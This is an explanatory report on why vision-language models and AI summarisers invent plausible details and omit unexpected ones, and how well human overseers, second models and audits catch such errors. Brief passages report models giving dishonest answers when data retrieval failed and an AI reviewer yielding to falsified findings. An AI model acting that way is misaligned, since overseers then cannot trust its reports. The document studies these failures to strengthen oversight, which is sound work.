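| SSAV | 49.4% → 32.8% | Four detector requests per object | Ren and colleagues |
| Weight on image-negative words | 57.0% → 48.8% | 1.1 points fewer real objects found | Shen and colleagues |
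| Stopping sooner | 57.0% → 24.4% | 11.8 points fewer real objects found | Shen and colleagues |

The methods that produce the least detailed output reduce inventions the most. REVERSE at its normal threshold has the best-documented balance, since it reduced inventions without mentioning fewer real objects. SSAV reduced inventions somewhat more, but it only deletes objects, so it can't add any that the model overlooked.

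### Does the association go away?

Contrastive decoding, ACE and SSAV don't change the model's parameters, so the association must still be there. REVERSE retrains the model, but most of its benefit comes from catching errors. After retraining alone, 36.3% of AMBER captions still contained an invention, compared with 36.4% before. The rate fell to 30.5% only when the model could go back and try again.

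HII-DPO and PURGE seem most likely to weaken the association itself, because they train on scenes in which it fails. Researchers could test this by checking whether expected objects make up a smaller share of the remaining inventions. They could also repeat the test in which an editor replaces the oven. If the association is gone, replacing the oven should no longer affect whether the model reports a nonexistent sink. A lower overall rate of inventions wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model that had only become more cautious would also invent less.

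The difference between removing an association and just catching its effects matters when a method is used on something its designers did not plan for. HII-DPO covers only the 80 types of object that CHAIR also counts, and SSAV checks captions against a fixed list of categories. A model could therefore stop inventing the listed objects but keep inventing others, and its score would not show this.

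The tests described here also provide little evidence about the strongest models. All of them used open models, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and many used LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Most of the methods need access to a model's logits or parameters, so only the developers could apply them to Claude, GPT or Gemini. SSAV's caption filter is an exception, because it needs only the picture and the finished text.

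Larger commercial models also scored higher on HaloQuest without any of these methods than the best open model did with REVERSE. GPT-4o scored 63.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 77.9%, compared with 45.1% for the open model. Methods that help LLaVA may therefore have fewer errors to correct in a frontier model, or may address errors that it no longer makes.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content, which resembles training a model to decline and is the closest test of that method on a frontier model. More than half of the improvement was gone by GPT-5.2, so the gains may not carry over to later versions even when a developer can apply such training at full scale.

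## What should a human overseer conclude from such a report?

Grounding methods reduce invented details but don't eliminate them, so readers of a caption, a summary or an agent's log still have to decide what to believe. Details that a model adds by association are hard to catch because the reader usually has the same associations. A person who reads "A kitchen with a stove and a sink" has no reason to doubt the sink, even if the image doesn't show one.

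Odd mistakes are much easier to spot than plausible ones. According to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an AI scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any cardiologist would notice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". Doctors often increase a dose for this reason, but according to the full record, this doctor did so because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was getting worse. A clinician found the error by checking the record, but someone with only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

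### How much is a "yes" worth?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a model's answer should change a reader's mind:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds are the probability that the object is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The hit rate is how often the model answers yes when the object is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers yes when the object is absent.

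On POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-8B had a hit rate of 92.1%. Its false-alarm rate was 3.2% for random objects and 23.1% for objects that usually appear with those in the picture. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the object is present by about 29 for a random object but only by 4 for a commonly associated one. With Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, the hit rates are 98.2% for random objects and 97.6% for associated ones, and the false-alarm rates are 6.3% and 20.2%, so the multipliers become about 16 and 5.

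The effect on a reader's beliefs depends on how likely the object was to begin with. The starting probabilities in this table are assumptions:

| Object | Probability before | After "yes", original labels | After "yes", corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 2% | 37% | 24% |
| Random object | 10% | 76% | 64% |
| Usual companion | 10% | 31% | 35% |
| Usual companion | 50% | 80% | 83% |

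When both objects start at 10%, a "yes" about the random object is far more convincing. But usual companions start with higher probabilities, since perhaps half of all kitchen photographs show a sink and very few show an umbrella. Comparing the first and last rows is therefore more realistic, and there the companion is more likely to be real. Readers who trust an expected detail more than a surprising one will often be right, but mainly because they already know what kitchens usually contain, since the model's answer adds fairly weak evidence.

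POPE's hit rate of 92.1% covers a mixture of present objects, so the rate for sinks in kitchens may be higher, but even a perfect hit rate would raise the original multiplier only from 4.0 to 4.3. The multiplier depends much more on the model. With the corrected labels, the multiplier for usual companions ranged from 3 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO to 24 for PaliGemma2-3B. It also depends on the kind of picture. On the deliberately misleading pictures in DASH-B, PaliGemma2-3B answered yes for 59.1% of the absent objects, so its multiplier there cannot exceed 1.7.

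When an object usually appears alongside others in an image, an overseer learns more from InternVL2.5-8B's "no" than from its "yes". If a sink has a 50% chance of being there, a "no" lowers that to 9% based on the original labels, or 3% based on the corrected ones.

These numbers apply to yes/no questions, in which someone has already named the object. To do the same calculation for a free report, in which the model selects what to mention, we would need to know how often captions mention a sink when there is one and when there isn't. Studies rarely publish those rates for individual objects.

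Asking a model to confirm its own caption doesn't solve the problem of invented details. When Li and colleagues introduced POPE, they found that InstructBLIP answered yes when asked about each of the 664 objects its captions had mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. Most of those objects were probably real, but InstructBLIP also confirmed any it had invented.

### When the report leaves something out

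Expectation can also make a model leave a real object out of its report, which matters most to an overseer looking for anomalies. In the ORIC tests, InternVL3-9B missed 31.2% of the objects that were unusual for the scene and wrongly reported 2.2% of randomly chosen objects that were absent. Suppose a security guard has 10,000 images, 100 of which show an out-of-place object, and asks the model about the right object each time. At those rates, the model would miss 31 of the 100. It would answer "no" for about 9,700 images, and 99.7% of those answers would be right, but a program that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time.

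A guard who reads free-form reports is worse off, because the model has to mention the object unprompted. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned only about half of the annotated objects on AMBER. If that rate held for a particular object, its omission from a caption would halve the odds that it was there. For an unusual object, omission is probably even weaker evidence of absence.

Human readers do not reliably make up for these omissions. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI suggestions. The AI missed a finding in 14 cases and reported a false one in another 14. When it missed a finding, the readers' eyes fixated less and their median sensitivity (the share of real findings they detected) fell by 32 percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance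 on mammography*.

People can also overlook what they don't expect to see. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of them missed it. A reviewer who checks an AI report statement by statement has a similarly narrow task, and none of the statements will point to an object that the model left out.

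*For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other healthcare, notes that omissions in written records may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognize what is absent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the omission rate in the clinical notes Asgari and colleagues checked was 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

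### Do readers notice plausible errors?

Most experiments on this question test wrong advice, which isn't quite the same as an invented detail. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

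The experiment shows that experts often accept a wrong answer even with the image in front of them. It can't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made almost a third of the later ones wrong.

Seeing an answer first may mislead people more than trust in AI does. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Warnings may not help much. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

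In a study closer to the task of checking an AI draft, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Epocrates adds that the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty replies unedited. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The errors included harmful omissions as well as false statements, and these summaries don't compare plausible errors with odd ones.

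By contrast, a small study by Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, found fewer errors in reports that started from AI drafts, though the difference could easily be chance. Three readers wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. The drafts also cut median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds.

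The result is too uncertain to be reassuring. It comes from 59 reports, and the paper doesn't give the share of planted errors that the readers removed. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which would draw attention to an invented finding but not to a missing one. Four of the researchers work for a company that makes radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

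Careful review can catch other kinds of errors. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often make no sense in context, so this is weak evidence about whether review catches errors that fit the context. For notes by AI scribes, *From authoring to editing* argues that the published evidence doesn't establish whether physicians review them competently, or even whether they review them at all. There seem to be no comparable studies of incident reports.

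### Reading a description of an image one cannot see

Blind and low-vision people depend on these reports more than most readers because they often can't compare a description with the image. Context helps them notice errors that don't fit the scene. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) mentions earlier research in which blind people recognized "accordion" as a mistake in a description of a kitchen. Context wouldn't help them notice an invented sink, because kitchens usually have one. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), participants found only about half of an object recognition system's errors.

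Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. For some images, participants received a single description. For others, they received a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A third version combined the nine descriptions into one text and summarized where the models agreed and disagreed.

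Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the combined version. Nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one, so this increase overstates how much better people became at finding them. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with a single description to 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the combined version. But they were still selective about what they flagged. Leaving aside matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 78% of the claims they flagged in single descriptions were false or speculative, compared with 80% for the list and 88% for the combined version.

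With a single description, the most common reason for doubting a claim was a lack of detail, which accounted for 13 of the 24 flagged claims. Judging by detail is risky, because a model that invents details will appear more reliable. With several descriptions, at least 94% of the flagged claims stood out because the descriptions disagreed. Comparing descriptions therefore works only if the models make different mistakes.

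### Would a second model make the same mistake?

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. An overseer who picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent check than expected, even if the models come from different developers.

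In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to the shared errors, but a vote that includes weaker models could be less accurate than the best model even without them. The paper's stronger evidence is that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, and a reader who saw only the votes couldn't have told which one.

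*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For n forecasts with errors of similar size and correlation r, averaging is as useful as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Some of this correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A photograph has no such uncertainty about the future, so errors in captions may be less correlated.

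None of these three studies tested images. DASH-B provides some evidence about them, because researchers chose its pictures for misleading two models, and the same pictures then misled many others. Models that learned from similar photographs and captions probably have similar associations, so they should be especially likely to make the same mistake when an object's usual companion is missing from the picture.

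Suppose a sink has a 50% chance of being in the picture, and a "yes" from InternVL2.5-8B raises this to 80%, as in the table. If a second model had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, its "yes" would raise the probability to 94%. If it instead repeated 70% of the first model's false "yes" answers, its "yes" would multiply the odds by only 0.921 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, and the probability would rise to 84%.

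It is also safer not to show the second model the first one's report. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gave an AI agent falsified findings after it had stated its position on a medical image. How readily the agent gave in depended on who had supposedly supplied the findings. This was only a pilot, but it suggests that a false finding can sway an AI reviewer much as it can a radiologist.

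### Checks with some experimental support

An overseer can check more directly by repeating the query with the input changed. If a model reports a sink whether or not the picture contains one, its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, the multiplier is 1, and the report provides no evidence for or against a sink being there.

Removing the image is the easiest test, but swapping it for another is more informative. A model that reports a sink without any photograph is clearly relying on something else. But a model that points out the missing photograph might still invent a sink when it sees a kitchen, so it is better to show it a similar kitchen that the overseer knows has no sink. For a summary, the overseer can delete the sentence that supports a claim, or change a name as Ladhak and colleagues did, and check whether the model still makes the claim.

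These comparisons need no access to a model's internals, so they also work with commercial models. Researchers have used them to show which cues affect an answer, but none of the studies covered here tested whether overseers who run them make better decisions. One or two repetitions give only a rough idea of the error rates, and an overseer can't repeat every query for every detail. The method makes most sense for a few expected details that would change a decision, such as a drug allergy in a patient's notes.

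The system should also report when an input is missing. In an experiment by Sethi and colleagues, dishonest answers nearly disappeared when the model had to state whether the data retrieval had succeeded. However, they tested only one model, and such a rule doesn't help when a model hasn't noticed the problem. Ordinary software can check for missing files more reliably by confirming that an image arrived and opens correctly before the model receives the question. This check is especially important for medical scans, because descriptions of missing scans tended to include disease.

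An unclear image is harder because the file arrives intact. In ScienceNews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, an article about a test of 13 models, researcher Anders Søgaard says "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". An overseer therefore shouldn't take a confident tone as a sign that the picture was clear enough. A report would be more useful if it stated which parts of the scene were blurred, hidden or out of frame, though a model can get that wrong too.

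### Checks that are still mostly proposals

Linking each claim to its evidence might help readers catch errors. A summary could link "worsening control" to a line in the patient's record, where the reader would find the real reason for the higher dose. *MAIRA-2* (2024) presents a similar system for chest X-rays, which links findings to places in the image. A radiologist who reviewed 20 of its reports phrase by phrase found two significant omissions and three misclassifications, and judged the reports acceptable as drafts that a more senior doctor should check. The review didn't test whether readers catch more errors with the links than without them.

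A link can also make a false claim more credible. A model that has mistaken a steel tray for a sink can link its claim about the sink to the tray. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind its advice. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. The article reports that radiologists followed wrong advice uncomfortably often. A heatmap shows what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge whether the highlighted area supports the claim. Omissions are also a problem, because there is no claim to link.

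*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* proposes a stricter rule for ultrasound, which is to treat AI text as an unverified draft and match every value and finding to the images and the patient's record. This would catch the false reason for the metformin dose, but it would also use some of the time the draft was supposed to save. The same review says no experiment has yet exposed ultrasound staff to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. To catch omissions as well, readers could write down their own findings from the image before they open the draft.

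Audits could at least measure how often errors get through. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They looked for hallucinations, omissions, material that didn't belong in the note, and bias, and rated how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, physicians also checked a random selection of their own notes. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* would have the treating physician complete an inventory of errors for every AI-written discharge document.

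Such audits have the same weakness as ordinary review, because the auditor may also expect the false detail. If auditors find a share d of the faulty notes and flag no sound ones, then

true error rate = error rate found ÷ d

The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues corrected about a third of the faulty replies. If auditors did no better and found errors in 5% of notes, about 15% of notes would have them. Auditors would probably miss associative confabulations more often than other errors, so the audit's results would also be misleading about which errors are most common.

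An organization could estimate d by planting errors in a small sample of test drafts, making half the errors plausible and half odd, and counting how many of each kind the reviewers catch. It would also need to delete some unusual but true details from the drafts, since reviewers who are good at removing false statements may still be poor at noticing what is missing.
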